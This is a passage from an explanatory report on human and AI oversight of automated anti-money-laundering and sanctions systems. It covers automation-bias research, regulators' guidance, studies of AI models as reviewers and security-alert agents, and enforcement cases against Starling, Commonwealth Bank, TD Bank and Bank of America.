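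Other studies found much less automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared published experiments and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. People paid by the task have a reason to finish quickly, which they can do by accepting the computer's answer. When experts did work that matched their own jobs, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent.

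The best evidence from a real workplace comes from American courts, where some judges receive a computed risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research, including the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they wrongly released and wrongly restricted defendants at rates that did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it.

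The judges might have decided most of the 70% of cases the same way without the score, so that figure does not show that the score swayed them. Nor is the other 30% evidence of good judgment, for the same reason that Emma's override rate isn't. The trial found no measurable harm or benefit from the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a study of sentencing in Virginia, where the influence of automated recommendations declined over time. That influence should have grown if judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves.

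Judges also differ in how well they override the advice. In a study of 62 judges, a minority made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether a defendant will misbehave before trial.

### What carries over to compliance staff

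None of these experiments involved people who review money laundering alerts, so any conclusion about those reviewers is partly guesswork. Compliance analysts probably miss fewer errors than the online workers did, since analysts have training and can lose their jobs over a bad decision.

The reassuring court result may not apply to compliance analysts either. A judge hears from both sides, learns facts that the score leaves out and has no manager. An analyst with 15 minutes per alert often sees only what the software displays, which makes it hard to disagree with the software. Most alerts are also false alarms, so an analyst who always accepts a recommendation to close will usually be right.

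The radiologists' task seems closer to alert review, because they also judged a series of cases on a screen, each with a suggestion beside it. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when a case is complex or its data conflict. Alerts with middling scores fit that description, and they are the ones banks are most likely to send to a person.

The finding about company interests probably applies most directly to compliance, since lending and personnel staff do similar work. If a bank praises its analysts for clearing the queue, they will probably learn to clear it, even if the manual requires independent judgment.

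### How employers review candidates

British recruitment shows how human review can lapse without anyone deciding to abandon it. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence that more than 30 employers volunteered to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Many were probably making solely automated decisions, although most believed their software only supported human decision-makers.

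Managers typically saw a score for each candidate and chose whom to advance. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence often suggested that they were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, the software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button to reject them.

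This manager's H is close to zero for wrongly rejected red candidates. The overall override rate could still look acceptable, because the manager rejects many green candidates after reading their answers. An employer should therefore calculate a separate override rate for each type of recommendation.

The ICO's *Key findings* describes a tension between efficiency and human involvement that was most noticeable when employers rejected applicants. In one example, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 833 hours, and saving that time is the main reason to buy the software.

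The ICO did not audit these employers or examine outcomes, so its findings do not show how many suitable candidates lost a chance. They do suggest caution about companies' own accounts of human review. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. But the manager in the case study could also have truthfully said that a person checks the output.

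Advisers in Poland's public employment offices could overrule an algorithm's decisions but had little chance to do so. From 2014 to 2019, the offices used the algorithm to place job seekers in one of three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history, and the category determined how much help they received. According to the EDPS, advisers had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared questions from their superiors. The screen also made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person.

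### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS uses the Polish case and other examples to challenge common assumptions about human oversight. The table lists each assumption with its example and a possible equivalent in a compliance department.

| Mistaken assumption | The EDPS's example | Possible equivalent in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The system will operate only in conditions its designers foresaw | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky | The bank launches a type of account that the model has never seen |
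| It will hand unusual cases to a person | A British health chatbot missed signs of heart attacks | An AI agent closes a case it should have escalated |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | The radiologists with wrong suggestions | Analysts read the verdict before the file |
| A decision is not automated if a human supervises it | English police officers often followed a tool's reoffending scores | Analysts accept nearly every recommendation |
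| Reviewers have authority | Outside advisers could not change the algorithm behind England's 2020 exam grades | An analyst can object to a refusal but not reverse it |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control | Analysts distrust the score and redo all its work |
| Reviewers have the means to override | The Polish advisers | Accepting takes one click, and overriding takes a long form |
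| Explanations improve oversight | The clinicians choosing antidepressants | A fluent summary hides a wrong closure |
| Review makes up for a weak system | IBM's cancer software recommended unsafe treatments, which many doctors lacked the time to challenge | The bank launches a poor model because "analysts will catch it" |
| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police officers had little training in using violence risk scores | Nobody has said when a score justifies closure |
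| Reviewers are able to do it | A safety driver was watching television when Uber's test car killed a pedestrian | Analysts lose concentration late in a shift |
| Reviewers have the right intentions | Australian officials processed automated welfare debts under targets for volume | Bonuses depend on the number of alerts closed |

The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate failures, and most of them had several causes. They can't show how often oversight fails, or how many errors reviewers caught in systems that never made the news.

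Australia's Robodebt scheme is the most instructive case for a company. According to the EDPS, officials had the power to stop wrong debt notices and understood the system well enough to do it. They let many through because management wanted speed, so better training or a clearer screen would hardly have helped.

The EDPS also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that companies automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. She called this "an impossible task". It is less hopeless in compliance, where a reviewer can phone the customer or find a letter that the software never received, but a reviewer who has only the software's own data is much closer to the position she described.

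### The checklist and the evidence for it

In its 2026 checklist, the EDPS turns these warnings into practical measures, but it cites no tests of those measures. Evidence from other sources is uneven.

Under the checklist, job descriptions should state that reviewers may override the system, and reviewers should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. No study described here compared reviewers who had these rights with reviewers who did not. The Polish case suggests that formal authority has little effect if managers punish reviewers for using it.

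To give reviewers enough time, the checklist limits their workload, bans other duties during review, and provides for rest periods after demanding decisions. Aviation research offers some indirect support, since it links time pressure to stronger automation bias, but it does not show whether a bank analyst should handle 20 alerts a day or 40.

The checklist also suggests regularly planting test cases and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. This is the most useful item because it can measure H directly. The bank could take old cases that ended in a confirmed crime, change the names and add a recommendation to close. If each of its 30 analysts received two a month and the team caught 48 of the 60, H would be 80%, with a margin of error from about 68% to 88%. At 20 minutes each, the cases would take 20 hours a month in total. Two cases are far too few to assess an individual,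 so the bank would have to collect results for a year or more before doing so.

To measure F, the bank needs planted cases in which closing the alert is the right decision. Without them, analysts could score perfectly by escalating everything. The bank must also remove planted cases before anyone reports them to the authorities. The EDPS hopes that planting cases keeps reviewers attentive, but the bank would have to test that separately.

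Under the checklist, organisations should document how often reviewers disagree when two people review a decision independently. This rate is informative even when nobody knows the right answer. If two analysts disagree on a third of cases, at least one of them is wrong in each of those cases.

The checklist recommends periodically testing how reviewers decide without the system's support. The nearest evidence comes from studies cited by Ziadeh and Knoche, in which people who formed their own view of a case before seeing the AI's recommendation relied on the AI more appropriately and decided more accurately than people who saw the recommendation first. A bank could cheaply run a small version of the court trial on its own staff by hiding the recommendation on a random tenth of alerts, including some planted ones, and comparing the results.

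The EDPS also wants employers to rotate reviewers between tasks so that review does not become a habit. Boredom seems to be a problem. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors disliked the repetition, even though they had to comment on at least five conversations a week, a very small workload by a bank's standards. They also couldn't see whether their comments changed anything.

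The researchers then added a filter for choosing conversations, which made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing examples with colleagues, which the tutors valued. The tutors still doubted whether the work mattered, because their doubts came from how the university had organised it. The lecturer had used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The study was small and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, but its lesson plausibly applies to banks, where analysts rarely learn what happened after they passed a case on.

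### AI systems as reviewers

Companies short of analysts can have one AI system check another's work. This does not satisfy a law that requires human review, but it could cover decisions that nobody would otherwise review. A company can also measure H and F far more cheaply for an AI reviewer than for a person.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five language models as reviewers on 19 tasks. In each task, an assistant had recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The reviewing model saw the candidate restaurants, excerpts from customer reviews and the recommendation, which it then accepted or rejected. Half of the recommendations failed exactly one requirement, and the model was always shown the excerpt that revealed the error.

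The researchers varied how the assistant described its work. Some recommendations came with no description, some with four steps, and some with a longer account of how the assistant had checked each requirement. The longest version also claimed that the assistant had re-examined a particular requirement, and this claim was false whenever the recommendation was wrong. The researchers also varied whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described. They ran each combination three times and collected 4,551 usable judgments.

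The models rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations however detailed the account was, but the long accounts made some models reject more good ones too. When the excerpts did not name the restaurant, Qwen3-Next 80B rejected 58% of good recommendations with no account and 96% with the longest one. The rate rose from 53% to 75% for MiniMax M2.5 and from 37% to 58% for Gemma 3 27B. For two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, it rose by only 8 and 11 percentage points, which could be chance in a sample this small.

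Across all five models, sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.42 to 2.68, while the response criterion (c) fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the models flagged problems more readily, even though they were no worse at telling real problems from false ones. A company that looked only at accuracy might have bought a more capable model when it needed one that flagged problems less readily.

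When excerpts had no labels, a stated reason for about 60% of the wrongful rejections was that the restaurant being described was unclear. Naming the restaurant eliminated this complaint and cut Qwen's rate of wrongful rejection with the longest account from 96% to 65%. But the rate still rose with the length of the account in the three affected models. In the worst case, Qwen's stated confidence did not help identify the errors. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 for wrongful rejections and 94.9 for correct acceptances.

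Whether the extra suspicion is worth having depends on how rare errors are. Chen and colleagues calculate that with equal numbers of good and bad items, a detailed account pays off only if a miss costs at least 15 times as much as a false alarm. At the invented bank, a miss costs £5,000 and a human review £20, a ratio of 250, so the detailed account would pay off if half the recommendations were wrong. But if the model checks 1,000 recommendations to close an alert and only 2 are wrong, the result reverses. With the model's error rates unchanged, the detailed account would send about 210 more correct closures to analysts, at a cost of £4,200, and prevent an average of 0.028 misses, worth £140.

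These results come from restaurant recommendations, which differ greatly from money laundering cases. The errors were plain and the evidence was complete, whereas in a bank's hardest cases a fact is missing from the file. The results do not show whether a polished write-up can hide an error that the evidence does not reveal. It still seems sensible to label every item of evidence with the customer or account it concerns, and to keep the first system's description of how thorough it was away from the reviewer.

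### Missing evidence in security alerts

Reviewing computer security alerts is closer to working through a compliance queue. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded company network. An attack had caused 225 of them, and the rest were harmless. Starting from a single alert, the agents had to decide what else to look up before dismissing it or escalating it to an analyst.

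The researchers compared five common ways of organising such an agent, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The agents often took an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless, and four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts when their searches returned no records. A bank's agent could make the same mistake if it searched for a company under a misspelled name, found nothing and closed the case.

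Agents that checked their own work introduced more errors than they corrected. When they reviewed and revised their decisions, they corrected 16 errors but changed 79 correct decisions to wrong ones. When they wrote and answered checking questions, they corrected 25 errors but changed 132 correct decisions to wrong ones. The agents mostly reinterpreted evidence they already had instead of looking for more.

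Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent plans the investigation and must commit to a proposed decision, while another runs the searches. A challenger, which does not share the first agent's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge then weighs both sides and requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. If something important is missing, the judge orders another round.

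This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. Those figures imply that it escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, which gives a d′ of about 4.1. Results were worse without the judge in a comparison on a smaller sample, so having a separate decision-maker seems to have helped.

There are two reasons to discount the result. The researchers designed the system after studying failures on these alerts, then tested it on the same alerts. The attack alerts were also unusually uniform. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225, and neither produced any harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms. Money launderers vary their methods more than that, so a bank should not expect to miss only 3%.

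The failures of self-review are more likely to carry over to other settings than the 3.1% figure. They suggest that an AI agent's verdicts, like a bank's models, need effective challenge from outside.

### Doubts about a human in every decision

Some financial regulators now doubt that a person can oversee every automated action. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic" and suggested that more sophisticated governance may be necessary. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board consider retaining overall accountability more important.

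Firms have made similar arguments. At meetings in late 2025, described in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several banks and insurers wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system may do. They thought the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. These firms would save money if regulators agreed, but their argument may still be right.

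In February, one member of a consortium that advises the Bank of England and the FCA warned that errors may become difficult to detect as firms use more AI, and that firms may have to monitor the individual parts of a system in real time rather than its output (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). If so, a person who sees only the final recommendation is badly placed to judge it, however conscientious they are.

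The evidence on reviewers partly supports these doubts. Faas and colleagues draw on a distinction between a person whose approval the process needs before it can produce anything and a person outside the process who can correct it. Someone who routinely approves every case, as the manager with the red candidates had come to do, is only a step in the process and provides no oversight.

The ICO draws a different conclusion from the same weakness. It tells British employers either to ensure that someone genuinely reviews every candidate, including the low-scoring ones, or to accept that the decision is automated and provide the legal safeguards. The EU's money laundering regulation will remove that choice for account refusals.

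The EDPS also wants people kept close to individual decisions because it considers oversight most consequential while a system is running, when a person can still step in before a decision takes effect. The invented bank might have learned in January from the system's overall results that it was closing too many small business accounts, but monitoring those results would not have kept the café owner's account open in September.

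Much of the disagreement arises because Breeden was speaking of all agent actions, whereas the ICO is concerned with significant decisions about people. An AI agent may run a dozen searches on one alert, and having an analyst confirm each one helps nobody. Closing an account happens once and can stop someone's wages, so a person can reasonably spend ten minutes reviewing that decision.

Monitoring outcomes still requires good reviewers, because the bank relies on people to judge whether the sampled decisions were right. If 1% of automatic closures are misses and the reviewers recognise 40% of them, the monitoring report will show a miss rate of 0.4%.

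## Finding, stopping and correcting a faulty system

Reviewers can correct only the cases that reach them. If a software fault keeps a whole class of payments out of a bank's monitoring system, those payments raise no alerts, and even a reviewer who makes no mistakes will not notice. Sampling the system's own records does not help either, because the missing payments are not in them.

Faults of this kind are still fairly easy to find. The bank only has to confirm that every customer and payment went through the check and that the check still triggers when it should, which does not require anyone to recognise an illicit payment.

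### Checks on the system itself

The simplest check matches the payments in the bank's ledger with those that the system screened. It has to compare individual reference numbers, because the totals still agree if a fault skips 50 payments and screens another 50 twice. The bank should also run the check separately for each type of payment, such as cheques or transfers abroad, because a fault can leave one type entirely unscreened.

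The bank also needs to know that its sanctions screening system is using the current list. A small program can download the official list every day and compare it, entry by entry, with the one the system has loaded.

Planted test cases show whether the system reacts. The bank creates a dummy customer with the name and birth date of a sanctioned person, makes sure no money can move, and waits for the alert. If a fault has removed a share *g* of the list, *n* randomly chosen test names have a 1 − (1 − *g*)^*n* chance of revealing it. When half the list is missing, five names have a 97% chance of revealing the fault. But if only yesterday's 10 additions are missing from a list of 3,000, 50 random names have only a 15% chance of including one, so the bank should always test the newest entries as well.

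The last check is to watch for sudden changes in the number of alerts. The invented bank receives about 360 a day. If alerts arrive independently, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about √360, or 19, so a day with fewer than 303 or more than 417 alerts (three standard deviations either way) needs an explanation. If a fault dropped a type of payment that normally produces a tenth of the alerts, the daily number would fall to about 324, which is within the normal range. Over a week, the bank would be 252 alerts short of the usual 2,520, well over the three-standard-deviation limit of about 150. If it counted alerts separately for each payment type, it would notice on the first day, when it received none of the expected 36 alerts. Real alerts come in clusters and follow paydays, so a bank would have to set these limits from its own history.

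### Starling Bank

Starling, a British online bank, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), its system compared individual customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people on the British sanctions list, those who were UK citizens or residents. The faulty setting dated from July 2017. The bank's compliance and risk staff found it on 30 January 2023, during a review of the whole screening process, when they saw that the system had raised no sanctions alerts on individual customers for seven months.

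A single random test name would have had a 98.7% chance of revealing the fault, but a tester who picked a sanctioned Londoner would have received an alert and concluded that the system worked. Monitoring alert numbers would also have revealed the fault, but Starling had no regular reports on them. The other two checks might well have found nothing, because every customer was screened and the list itself may have been complete. The fault lay in how the system matched customers with the list.

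In March 2021, nearly two years before the review, the FCA had written to Starling that the bank was screening customers only against people known to live in the UK or have links to it, which contradicted its own policy. Starling had accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person whose move to Britain the authorities had missed, and gave little reason for doing so. Some people at the bank must therefore have known roughly what the system left out. The compliance function should have tested the system against the policy then, and the board should have asked for the result.

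At least one sanctioned person opened an account with Starling. The FCA fined the bank £28,959,426 after a discount for settling. The fine also covers 54,359 accounts that the bank opened for high-risk customers despite a formal restriction it had accepted in 2021.

That second failure provides some evidence that automatic checks work. Starling began testing its compliance with the restriction daily in January 2023 and had automated the tests by the end of May. The number of high-risk customers it wrongly accepted then fell sharply, although it did not report a month without any until April 2024. Starling was also strengthening its management and compliance staff at the time, so the tests may not explain the whole fall.

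### Commonwealth Bank

In 2012, Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced machines that accepted up to A$20,000 in cash at a time and credited it to an account automatically. Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency. Fox Business' *Commonwealth Bank Blames Coding Error for Alleged Breaches of Money-Laundering Law* gives the bank's explanation that an unrelated software update in late 2012 introduced a coding error, which stopped the machines from creating these reports.

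The error became apparent only in 2015. In its settlement notice, Commonwealth Bank of Australia (2018) admitted filing 53,506 reports late. The bank reviewed and filed most of them only after AUSTRAC pointed them out, according to Banking Day's *CBA pays $700m to shut down money laundering case*.

This was the easiest of the faults to find, because the bank's own records contained both the deposits and the reports. A daily check of large cash deposits against filed reports would have found, on average, nearly 50 unreported deposits a day. The compliance function should have insisted on this check and repeated it after every software update, including updates that seemed unrelated to reporting.

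The Commonwealth Bank of Australia and AUSTRAC agreed on a penalty of A$700 million for this and other failures. The Federal Court of Australia (2018) also declared that the bank had broken its risk assessment duties 14 times in connection with the machines. Banking Day attributes A$125 million of the penalty to the late reports, or about A$2,300 each, and another A$100 million to a failure to monitor about 778,000 accounts. The bank had argued that the late reports should count as a single course of conduct. That argument has some merit, since one mistake caused them, but each missing report deprived the authorities of separate information.

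### TD Bank

TD Bank's American subsidiary left 92% of its transaction volume out of automatic monitoring for more than six years, which the US Department of Justice described as intentional. The unmonitored transactions included most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, which handles most American wages and direct debits. The bank also launched new services, such as the payment app Zelle, without making sure that its monitoring covered them.

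Comparing the ledger with the monitored payments would have shown the same enormous gap every day, and the bank's auditors and regulators had already told it about weaknesses in its monitoring. The executives who held the budget could have acted, and when they did not, the board could have. A bank can make such a gap harder to create by refusing to launch any payment service until the coverage check includes it.

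TD Bank's failures became public through government investigations, and the bank did not voluntarily disclose its wrongdoing. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. The bank agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion in total.

### Bank of America

Official findings against Bank of America in October 2026 also concern automated controls. *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, records the bank's admission that it wilfully broke anti-money-laundering law between January 2018 and July 2025. In such cases, "wilfully" includes reckless disregard. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports the OCC's finding that the bank's monitoring system had not properly monitored trillions of dollars in transactions. The bank had also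 known for years that it was not passing potentially suspicious activity to investigators.

The threshold for opening a case seems to have been part of the problem. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* describes software that grouped alerts and gave each group a risk score. In an earlier order, the OCC (2024) found that Bank of America's monitoring system lacked appropriate thresholds for opening cases. A system can therefore generate alerts that no investigator sees, so a coverage check should follow each alert to a person or to an approved closing rule.

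The penalties total about $1.21 billion, because FinCEN's $1.2 billion gives credit for the OCC's $750 million, as TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration’s Anti-Corruption Priorities* explains. The remaining $11.7 million went to OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, and that small settlement is the most instructive part for anyone who runs a screening system. Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026) sets out several faults:

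- For five weeks in 2023, an error at a supplier left the sanctions list out of date. The bank noticed in July, about a month after another American bank had blocked one of the payments.
- In February 2025, the system failed to load the previous day's additions. The bank processed 26 payments for a newly sanctioned ship manager that day.
- A suppression rule automatically released alerts that matched ones an analyst had earlier cleared as false positives. Some of the payments it released went to or through sanctioned banks.
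- The system ranked alerts as low or medium priority even when a customer's name and birth date both matched a sanctioned person exactly. Three such people made 31 transactions. The bank corrected the ranking six months after someone first identified the problem.

A daily list comparison would have caught the two outdated lists. Detecting the ranking fault requires a test that checks both whether the alert appears and where it ranks in the queue. For the suppression rule, compliance staff could have reopened every suppressed match whenever the list changed.

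### What enforcement cases leave out

Regulators publish only failures that somebody found and thought worth punishing. They publish nothing when a bank's morning check catches an outdated list before any payment goes through, or when a fault remains undiscovered. So nobody can use the published cases to work out how often systems fail or what share of faults each check would catch.

The right check is also easy to name once the fault is known. Staff at Commonwealth Bank of Australia would have had to think of matching deposits with reports before anyone suspected that an unrelated update could stop the reports. Most of these documents are settlements, so their accounts of who knew what partly reflect what both sides could accept. They do show that very large gaps can last for years in well-staffed banks. Commonwealth Bank had spent more than A$400 million on financial compliance systems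 over eight years and employed hundreds of people to fight financial crime.

### Who may halt the system

When a check fails, someone has to decide within hours whether to halt the system, so a committee that meets once a month can't make that decision. Starling had trouble even with the 2021 restriction, which it had applied for itself and had to follow at once. According to consultants whose findings the FCA describes, its senior managers had different ideas of who was responsible for the restriction, and nobody had told the engineers changing the software that the restriction existed. A bank needs a named person on duty, with a deputy, and engineers who know whom to call at night.

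The authority that person needs depends on what is being halted. Any team leader should be able to suspend automatic closure, because the alerts then go to reviewers and the worst result is a backlog. The law firm Willkie (2026) describes an OCC order against Community Federal Savings Bank, where an automated triage system had closed alerts that needed review. Suspending such a system early does less harm than finding out later which alerts it should not have closed.

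A bank that turns off transaction monitoring but keeps making payments leaves transactions unmonitored, as TD Bank did, even if it has a good reason. If it turns off sanctions screening, it may make a forbidden payment within minutes, and American authorities can fine it even if it did not know who the recipient was. If the bank stops all payments instead, it may miss the legal deadlines for executing transfers, and its customers may not receive their wages. Only the compliance officer or the accountable senior manager should therefore decide to suspend detection, and they should decide at the same time what replaces it.

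| Faulty part | What the bank stops | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic closure | The closing rule | Reviewers read the alerts, most serious first |
| Automatic refusal of customers | The refusals | People decide; applicants wait |
| Transaction monitoring | The faulty version | The last sound version or fixed rules; the bank stores the payments and screens them again later |
| Sanctions screening | The faulty version, and any payment it cannot screen another way | A backup system with the current list; the bank holds high-risk payments for manual checks |

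A bank can store payments and check them later for money laundering, because it can still report what it finds, but this does not work for sanctions, where the payment itself is the offence.

The bank has to prepare these replacements in advance. The invented bank would need about seven more analysts to operate for a month without automatic closure. A substitute chosen in a hurry may also be unsuitable. Even in normal operation, Starling had been screening payments with a tool designed for screening customers.

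### Rechecking past decisions

The recheck should start from the date the fault began, which may be years before anyone noticed it. The version numbers and thresholds in the decision log help establish that date and find the affected cases. Bank of America learned in March 2022 that it had processed payments involving sanctioned banks but, according to Mr. Sanctions, ran only one narrow recheck. It did not find the full extent of the problem until OFAC sent it a subpoena in January 2025. By March 2025 it had processed 403 such payments, worth $14.3 million. FinCEN's order now requires the bank to work with a third party to find and report suspicious transactions that went undetected, according to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026).

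Rechecking can produce more alerts than a bank can read. Starling rescreened its 3.5 million active customers in two weeks, producing about 48,000 alerts. It then rechecked nearly 4 million past payments, and the systematic screening produced 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments. Even at five minutes each, reading them all would take 46 analysts a year. The review ran from May 2023 to September 2024.

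After rescreening its customers, a bank should review exact matches first, then accounts that still hold money, because it can still freeze that money. When Bank of America rescreened all its customers in September 2023, it was not prepared for the number of alerts and did not get to one about a business owned by a sanctioned person until about July 2024.

Smaller faults are easier to manage. The invented bank's auditors found that the closing rule had ignored a condition for new accounts held by long-standing customers. If the rule wrongly closed 150 alerts a month for six months, reviewers will need 225 hours to read the 900 alerts. They can expect seven or eight to be suspicious, at the rate of 5 in 600 that the validators found earlier. The bank should also correct the labels on those cases before it next trains the model.

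Faults can also harm innocent people. If the system wrongly refused customers or froze their money, the bank has to recheck those decisions too, though no regulator's sanctions list will prompt it to do so.

### Who has to be told

A British bank must tell the FCA about anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know. Starling reported the screening fault 17 days after finding it, having already corrected the setting. The previous summer, in July 2022, it had discovered that 294 customers it had expelled for financial crime reasons had been able to open new accounts because a control was broken. It fixed the control within a day but took more than a month to tell the FCA, which later wrote that it was disappointed.

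The recheck also creates reporting duties. British banks must report sanctions breaches to the Treasury's sanctions office at the earliest opportunity. American banks generally have 30 calendar days from first detecting the relevant facts to report a suspicious transaction, so they cannot hold all their findings for one final report.

Early disclosure also saves money. When a bank reports a less serious sanctions violation itself, OFAC calculates the base penalty from half the transaction's value. For other violations it uses a fixed schedule. Bank of America disclosed only 62 of its 475 apparent violations voluntarily, and many of its answers to OFAC were incomplete or late. Mr. Sanctions reports that the bank received no reduction for cooperation or for the repairs it had made.

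If the fault led to a wrong refusal or a delayed payment, the bank should tell the affected customers, apologise and give them a way to claim losses. The bank must not write to people whose past payments now look suspicious, because that would warn them.

### Approving the restart

Starling corrected its customer screening, tested it and restarted it on 10 February 2023, 11 days after discovering the fault. In November, outside testers confirmed that it worked, and the following March they confirmed that the payment screening worked. A bank can hardly leave sanctions screening off for nine months while it waits for independent testers, so it makes sense to approve a restart in two stages, first after the bank's own tests and then after independent ones.

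Before a provisional restart, someone who did not write the correction should repeat the test that exposed the fault, using new test names that the engineers have not seen, and confirm that the system now passes. The corrected system should also reprocess a past month of cases so that validators can review every changed decision. If the numbers are far from what the validators expected, they need to know why before the system goes live. The accountable senior manager then approves the restart, with daily coverage checks and a date for the independent test. The old replacement should stay ready for use until that test is complete.

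The correction also needs checking long after the board has stopped discussing the incident. In August 2026, the broker UBS Financial Services agreed to pay $125 million to FinCEN, largely because it had not made changes required after a similar case in 2018, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026). The law firm Troutman says more than 50,000 foreign currency transfers, worth over $10 billion, went unmonitored as a result. The regulator had already identified the fault, so the company could have counted the monitored transfers each month and reported the count to the board until it matched the ledger. This would have shown that the fault had not been fixed.

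## Whether oversight earns trust

Trust is what people believe about a company and what they will risk on that belief, whereas trustworthiness is how well the company's system and supervision work. Starling attracted millions of customers while it screened against only a small part of the British sanctions list. Those customers presumably trusted the bank, since they gave it their money, but none could see how it screened people.

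Researchers who study trust usually ask people to rate a decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity. These perceptions influence trust but do not fully determine it. The café owner whose account the bank closed might consider the bank's reviewers competent and still keep her savings elsewhere. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, studies of automated decisions often defined trust incompletely or not at all.

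### When a person makes the final decision

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested how the division of work between people and software affects the views of those being judged. In an online experiment, 223 people read about a city looking for illegal holiday rentals and imagined being a property owner. In one version, software evaluated a property and sent the owner a warning letter by itself. In the other, the software flagged the property, and a civil servant evaluated its output and decided whether to send the letter.

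Fairness ratings were much higher when a civil servant decided, by about 1.25 points on a scale from −3 to 3. The decision-making arrangement accounted for about 32% of the variation in perceived ability, 24% for integrity and 18% for benevolence. The average benevolence rating rose from −1.68 to −0.49, so participants still doubted the city's goodwill even when a person decided.

Whether the software applied fixed rules or calculated a probability made no clear difference to perceived integrity. This is surprising because 20 of the 21 holiday landlords the researchers interviewed beforehand judged integrity by the basis for the decision. Participants who agreed with the city's rental policy rated the decision-maker's integrity slightly higher. A bank that asks customers whether its refusals are fair may therefore partly measure what they think of money laundering rules.

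An earlier experiment, reported in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023), found that human oversight had no detectable effect on perceived fairness. It used an imagined loan application in which a person checked only the decisions where the software's confidence was low. A right to contest the decision did raise perceived fairness, as *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also notes. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people give more credit to a human who decides than to one who supervises. That may be right, but the experiments also differed in subject and method, so comparing them does not settle the matter.

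Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, measured how much applicants value human involvement compared with other safeguards. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants were wrongly rejected, and what rights applicants had.

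| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that an applicant chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from AI, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides among applicants whom AI has let through, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| The applicant can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
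| The applicant receives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks the system for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued an appeal about as much at an error rate of 30% as at 10%, although it could help three times as many qualified applicants at the higher rate. The value they placed on the option to ask for a human and on the bias audit also hardly changed. Applicants may value an appeal as a sign of respect, not only as a way to correct mistakes. They may also doubt that appeals work in a company that makes so many mistakes. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

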